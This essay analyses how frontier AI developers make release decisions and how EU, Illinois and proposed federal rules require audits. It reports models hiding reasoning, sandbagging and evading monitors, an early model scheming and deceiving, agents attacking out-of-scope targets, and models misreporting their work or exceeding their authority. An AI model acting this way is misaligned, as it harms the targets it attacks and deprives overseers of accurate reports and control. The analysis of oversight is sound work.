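A reviewer should look for the assumptions that connect the evidence to each claim. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the jailbreak requests, so the first claim depends heavily on the other safeguards. If the classifiers stop 95 per cent of harmful requests and fail independently of the model's refusals, only about 0.4 per cent of the requests get through both. But wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from a classifier. In the worst case, the classifiers miss every request the model fails to refuse, and 8.5 per cent get through.

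The second claim has a more serious weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI still released the model, arguing that these results came largely from tests in which it had asked Astra to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in other tests.

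That defence is reasonable but partly circular, because a model that hides its reasoning better may also hide that it has noticed a test. OpenAI itself calls for auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

The Forum recommends that outsiders review the whole argument, with enough time to question the developer and see revised versions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. Such a review can find weak inferences, but reviewers also need to repeat some of the tests, because a well-reasoned argument can still rest on an incorrect test result.

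### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders who make the decision are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. The index, published in July, has seven experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The index makes several criticisms that bear on release decisions:

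- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous limit.
- Many thresholds are descriptions that nobody can measure.
- It is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of its executives.
- At xAI, no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.
- OpenAI should assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use begins, rather than afterwards.

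The companies' main argument against pausing alone is that a less careful competitor could take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, these statements apply only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The statements don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

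The competitive argument has some force, but accepting it means the promise would no longer apply to developers under pressure from a rival, who are the most tempted to release too early.

Events since June have weakened two of the criticisms. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, without waiting for competitors. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. By September, it required new models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI chose when to pause and resume, so they don't show what it would do during a longer delay.

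The index has limits. The reviewers choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, their individual grades are confidential, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company engages with the institute's own survey. The index's criticism of who holds authority is its most useful part because it doesn't depend on the grades. An advisory group with a veto might be too cautious, since nobody would blame it for the benefits lost when it blocked a model. A good compromise would let executives overrule the group only in writing and require them to send a copy to the board and any embedded evaluator.

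### An invented release decision

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a release decision depends on the quality of the test and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it is absent.

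Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 20. It would clear 855 of the 900 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.3 per cent. If the test detects the ability only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the models underperform on purpose, it misses 60 dangerous models and the chance rises to 60 in 915, or about 6.6 per cent.

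The developer then assigns a value to each outcome:

| Choice | If the model is harmless | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −300 |
| Staged release | +6 | −30 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, full release is worth 10(1 − p) − 300p on average, or 10 − 310p, and staged release is worth 6 − 36p. Full release is best when p is below 4 ÷ 274, or about 1.5 per cent. Staged release is best between that point and 6 ÷ 36, or about 17 per cent. Above 17 per cent, the value of staged release is negative, so withholding the model is best.

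| What the developer knows | Chance of danger | Full release | Staged release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | −21 | +2.4 | Staged |
| Passed the better test | 2.3% | +2.9 | +5.2 | Staged |
| Passed the weaker test | 6.6% | −10.3 | +3.6 | Staged |
| Failed the better test | 64% | −188 | −17 | Withhold |

Passing either test would not change the decision, because staged release was already the best choice. The tests are useful because the developer would withhold a model that failed. Across both possible results, the better test raises the average value of the decision from 2.4 to 4.5, and the weaker one raises it to 3.3. If the developer planned a staged release whatever the result, neither test would improve the decision, though either could still make the system card look better.

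The test would have to detect at least 87 per cent of dangerous models for a pass to justify full release. A second pass on an equally good, fully independent test would also be enough, since it would lower the chance of danger to about 0.5 per cent. But the two tests may not be independent, because a model that hides its ability from one may also hide it from the other.

The calculation also leaves out who gains and who is harmed. The company and its customers receive most of the benefit, while a cyberattack could harm people who have never used the model. If the company counts only a tenth of the harm, its losses shrink to −30 for full release and −3 for staged release. Full release then looks best at probabilities up to about 13 per cent, so the company would choose it without running any test.

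Open weights change the calculation in the other direction. A staged release loses only 30 because the developer can notice the danger and stop. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, so the loss might be 1,000 rather than 300. Publishing would then be better than a staged release only if the chance of danger was below about 0.4 per cent. The developer also couldn't learn from early users before committing itself.

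In practice, nobody knows the 10 per cent or the 80 per cent figure precisely. The detection rate is especially hard to estimate for new dangers because evaluators rarely have a set of models known to be dangerous. The calculation is therefore more useful for checking whether a decision depends on a doubtful assumption than for making the decision.

### Release decisions from 2019 to 2026

The question for real releases is also whether the company would have acted differently if the evaluation had produced the opposite result. Outsiders can only infer the answer, usually from the company's own account.

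| Model | Evidence | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fluent text, with possible misuse but no measured harm | Staged release | Full release after nine months |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early version often deceived people in tests, and biological risk was uncertain | Release of a later version with stronger biological safeguards | A gap in the safeguards until April 2026 |
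| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores and user ratings, but doubts among expert testers | Full release | Withdrawal within days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber ability | Release with limits | AISI's report of simulated attacks on out-of-scope targets |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on staying within its authority and reporting its work | No release | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

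OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 mainly because it thought people might misuse it. When it released the full model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, and others had already built a similar model. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI chose to wait before most of the evidence was available.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, internally or publicly, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. According to the system card, Anthropic had already seen similar problems in its own tests and attributed them largely to a training fault, which it then corrected. Apollo's advice therefore probably confirmed a decision Anthropic would have made anyway. The biological tests had a clearer effect. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed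 the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution, although they did not cover contractors' conversations until the following April.

OpenAI gave the wrong evidence too much weight when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The model scored well on OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and it decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts. Users quickly noticed that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after the launch. It later promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when other scores were good.

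The user ratings were a particularly poor basis for that decision because people often enjoy flattery. A vague doubt from an experienced tester is hard to weigh against a precise score, but it can reveal that the tests are measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week and asked the testers to find examples.

#### GPT-6 Astra

The evaluations of GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these access limits would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

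There is less evidence that the evaluations could have stopped the release. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, so it must have prepared the launch while the assessment was still under way. It also released the model despite the findings about hidden reasoning. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra had attacked out-of-scope targets in a simulation, which OpenAI's own tests of similar behaviour had not predicted.

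OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, so outsiders examined the model before its release. But the published findings don't show what result would have made OpenAI delay the release further.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an evaluation changing a decision. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. In a Reuters report relayed by Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often, but was not good enough at staying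 within its authority or telling users what it had done.

None of these faults involves a capability threshold. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level in cyber, so its reason for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's behaviour, which it judged by a standard stricter than its published thresholds. That is encouraging, but OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for this standard. The decision may have been easier because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny over its agents' attacks.

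The cancellation applied to one model rather than the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. It includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, areas close to those where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its High level for self-improvement, meaning it could contribute substantially to building better AI systems.

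OpenAI tightened the cyber limits again for GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the model took control of the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluation clearly shaped the product in this respect, and OpenAI accepts that the new limits make GPT-6.2 Astra less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work.

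Other findings make it harder to say that OpenAI had fixed the problems that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. When reporting on their work, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met, which resembles the second fault Jain had described. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report its work much more honestly than the cancelled model, since this comparison was only with GPT-6 Astra. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the original standard or OpenAI changed it.

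Both models were also easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

Tests of the model's biological ability gave conflicting results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that OpenAI found little progress since GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio's results were mixed, but another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back. The results don't prove this, since the evaluators used different tests. But OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical in biology, and that rating could be too low if the model hid some of its ability. OpenAI is already preparing safeguards for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. It would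 be safer to apply some of them early, much as OpenAI did with cyber in August, until someone explains the conflicting results.

### Monitoring and withdrawal after release

A staged release reduces risk only if the developer learns something from each stage and is willing to stop. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and promised to continue testing before making it more widely available. The preview could reveal problems that testers had missed, but its users were not necessarily typical of later customers, and an attacker might wait for the wider release.

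For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring from internal use to every customer task in which the model uses tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may review the action before continuing. For companies that use the API, the task stops.

According to OpenAI, detectors in the internal system inspect the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

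This would have been a great improvement during the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not trace to its own agents until a week after it ended. Still, an agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the automatic stop matters more than the alert to staff.

False alarms limit how strict such a system can be. In another invented example, suppose that 10 of every million tasks are dangerous, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also stops 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks. It would stop about 1,000 harmless tasks to catch 9 dangerous ones. OpenAI warns that its monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. If customers complain, the company will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. The company should therefore publish how many dangerous tasks the monitor misses in tests and how often it interrupts people.

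Withdrawal is easiest when the company has an earlier version ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is harder when customers have built products around the new model, or when the earlier version has a serious fault. Companies can prepare by keeping the old model running for a few weeks and by deciding in advance what evidence would make them switch back, such as a single confirmed attack on a real organisation or a jailbreak that they can't block within two days.

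Governments can also overrule a developer's release decision. Anthropic approved Claude Fable 5 through its own process and released it to the public in June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

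## Laws and agreements that require audits or evaluations

AI companies agreed voluntarily to most of the outside evaluations described so far. Some laws now require tests, reports or audits, but few require an outsider to examine the developer. China's rules, for instance, call for testing and filing before release. Three U.S. states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, but only Illinois requires an independent audit.

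### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means serious risks from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce these risks, and the Act allows either internal or external testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

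A company can meet the duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. One that doesn't sign still has the duties and needs another way to show that it complies. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers these models. Signatories run quick evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training. Before the model goes on the market, they carry out a full assessment:

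1. They identify the systemic risks.
2. They analyse each one.
3. They decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from their own safety framework.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and start again.

Signatories have to justify their criteria and report to the EU's AI Office, but the Code lets them set their own thresholds. Two companies could therefore get the same test result, make different decisions, and both comply with the Code.

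The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories are exempt if the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The exception for comparable models makes sense for a small update to a model that outsiders have already tested. The other exception is easier to abuse. If a company offers four days of access and insists on approving the report, every good evaluator may turn it down, and the company could then say it had tried. This exception will work as intended only if the AI Office checks the terms the company offered.

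The Code also entitles evaluators to adequate access, and its examples include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluators have had far less access than this, so the effect of the requirement depends a lot on what the AI Office accepts as "adequate".

The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Without enough technical staff, the office would have trouble spotting a risk assessment that is well written but unsound.

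### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits but otherwise generally tracks California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

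SB 315 had support from both parties. It passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers have to register with the state, but the audits don't start until 2028.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, need an auditor. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must still publish a basic report on it.

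The Act covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The Act therefore does not require auditors to examine discrimination or sexual deepfakes.

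A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model. It must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, but the Act sets no minimum, so a company could apparently report that no third party had tested the model. A company also doesn't need the state's approval to release a model.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures, and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework.

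The auditor needs people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. State officials also receive the redacted version, so they may find it hard to judge whether the company has hidden a serious finding.

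In Illinois, companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's usual system. The state does not assign auditors randomly, pay them from a central fund or routinely recheck their work. The ban on payments tied to results therefore removes only part of auditors' incentive to be lenient.

The Act's whistleblower protection also doesn't extend to disclosures made to auditors. It covers disclosures to the state, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably want protection before telling an auditor about a broken safeguard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Act's whistleblower rules go further than California's, and that New York has none. Large developers in Illinois must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

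A poor audit doesn't stop a release. The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that members of the public can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek fines, but employees can sue over retaliation.

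### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a stricter system. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined audits with a federal override of state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of that draft. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

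The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits of two tiers of companies, defined by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. Large developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on frontier models but earned only $100 million a year would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

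Large developers would have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, although the auditor would also have a right of access to staff and systems. Very large developers would need a second kind of check from an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models it only uses internally. It would work like this:

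1. The verifier sends a report to the government and the company at the same time, at least once every six months.
2. The company has 14 days to say how it will correct any faults.
3. The verifier has another 7 days to give its opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

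If the verifier later learns something that invalidates its findings, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Sending the report to the company and officials at the same time prevents the company from softening it before officials see it. The government could also order another assessment to check the verifier's findings, like the rechecks in Gujarat. A verifier would have a reason not to be lenient, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It would keep its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the company failed to make.

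But the company would still choose its verifier, and the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to calculate either, so two licensed verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

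### The rules side by side

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers above set levels of revenue and spending |
| What outsiders check | The model's systemic risks | Whether the company follows the Act and its own framework | The same for the framework and, at the largest companies, whether it is adequate |
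| Who checks | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | A third party hired by the company | A third party hired by the company, and a licensed verifier for the largest |
| When | Before the model goes on the market | Every year | Every year, and at least every six months for the largest |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office receives the company's report | The public and the state, with redactions | The public, with redactions, and federal officials in full on request for licensed verifiers' reports |
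| After a bad result | More safeguards and a new assessment | Possible fine | Possible fine, or an order to suspend the model |

The maximum penalties for the same fault can differ greatly. Suppose a company's framework promises to filter every conversation for help with biological weapons, but the filter doesn't cover contractors for 330 days, which resembles the real gap at Anthropic. An annual auditor in Illinois could find the fault, and the fine could reach $1 million if the whole gap counted as one first violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $330 million.

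The rules on reporting incidents also differ. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger a mandatory report under California's SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The Illinois definition, also narrow, covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, although it can also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring if it greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control, which is much better for auditors because an incident that hurt nobody may be the best available evidence of a fault that could hurt people later.

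### Whether companies comply

Illinois's audits haven't started, so the best evidence on compliance comes from older rules. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires audits of AI hiring tools but has led to few published audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

When an employer hasn't published an audit, it is hard to tell whether it is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. This should be less of a problem in Illinois, because computing power and revenue are easier to establish than the role of software in a hiring decision. The state will also publish a list of registered developers, so anyone will be able to see whether a company on the list hasn't published an audit.

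Voluntary promises are harder to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included internal and external testing, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on safety. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

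The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their model weights. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, and most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish evidence. Some of the companies mostly didn't develop their own models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly suited them. The wording was also vague. One commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what counted as evidence of that.

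The study therefore measures what outsiders could confirm, rather than what companies did. Its findings are still a serious criticism of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, say what evidence would show a company had met it, and require the company to publish that evidence, perhaps six months later.

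This advice also applies to the White House Accord of September 2026, which is voluntary too. A signatory that breaks its word may suffer more from bad publicity, but the accord gives regulators no power to fine it. Until signatories publish evidence that outsiders can check, readers can infer little about their behavior from their signatures.

### Arguments over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits want companies to prove their claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. It compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content and requires outside audits. A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to stop using auditors after an unwelcome report, and it prevents competitors from saving money by skipping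 audits.

Critics reply that the methods aren't ready. Evaluators can't reliably tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and there is no settled procedure for auditing an AI company. A law that required today's tests could force companies to keep running them after they stop measuring anything useful.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the FRONTIER Act addresses the worry about outdated tests by licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could then change their methods as models change. This is a good answer, but it doesn't make the new methods accurate. The government would have to decide whether a verifier's methods were adequate before granting a licence, and it would face the same scientific uncertainty as everyone else.

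The objection is much weaker against compliance audits. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a filter was on, a promised test took place before launch, or executives overruled the safety team. Accountants and security auditors have long checked similar records. It makes sense to require these audits now, but to be more cautious about penalties that depend on a verifier's estimate of catastrophic risk.

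Another common objection is cost. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it covers only the few companies with the most powerful models. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying the rules to large investments in AI spares start-ups from unnecessary red tape. The reply is convincing on money, since even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that needs one in Illinois only 1 per cent of its revenue. Expert time is scarcer, because the same few dozen organisations would also be doing voluntary evaluations. If several large developers needed audits at once, the audits might be rushed.

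The most serious objection is that audits can become a box-ticking exercise. If the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. For example, it could replace a promise of 20 days of outside testing before every release with a promise to "consider appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break. Companies have already weakened some of their voluntary promises, and the risk of a fine gives them another reason to do so.

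Illinois partly guards against this by making companies publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. That could embarrass a company that removes a clear promise, but it won't affect a company whose promises were vague from the start. The FRONTIER Act would go further. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework, and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest companies' frameworks were adequate. Illinois could get some of the same benefit by asking auditors to list the promises that were too vague to check.

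Minimum requirements would also make audits easier to compare. Under the Illinois law, auditors could report that two companies had substantially complied, even if one had a demanding framework and the other a weak one. Customers would need to read the frameworks as well as the audit findings to know which company had done more.
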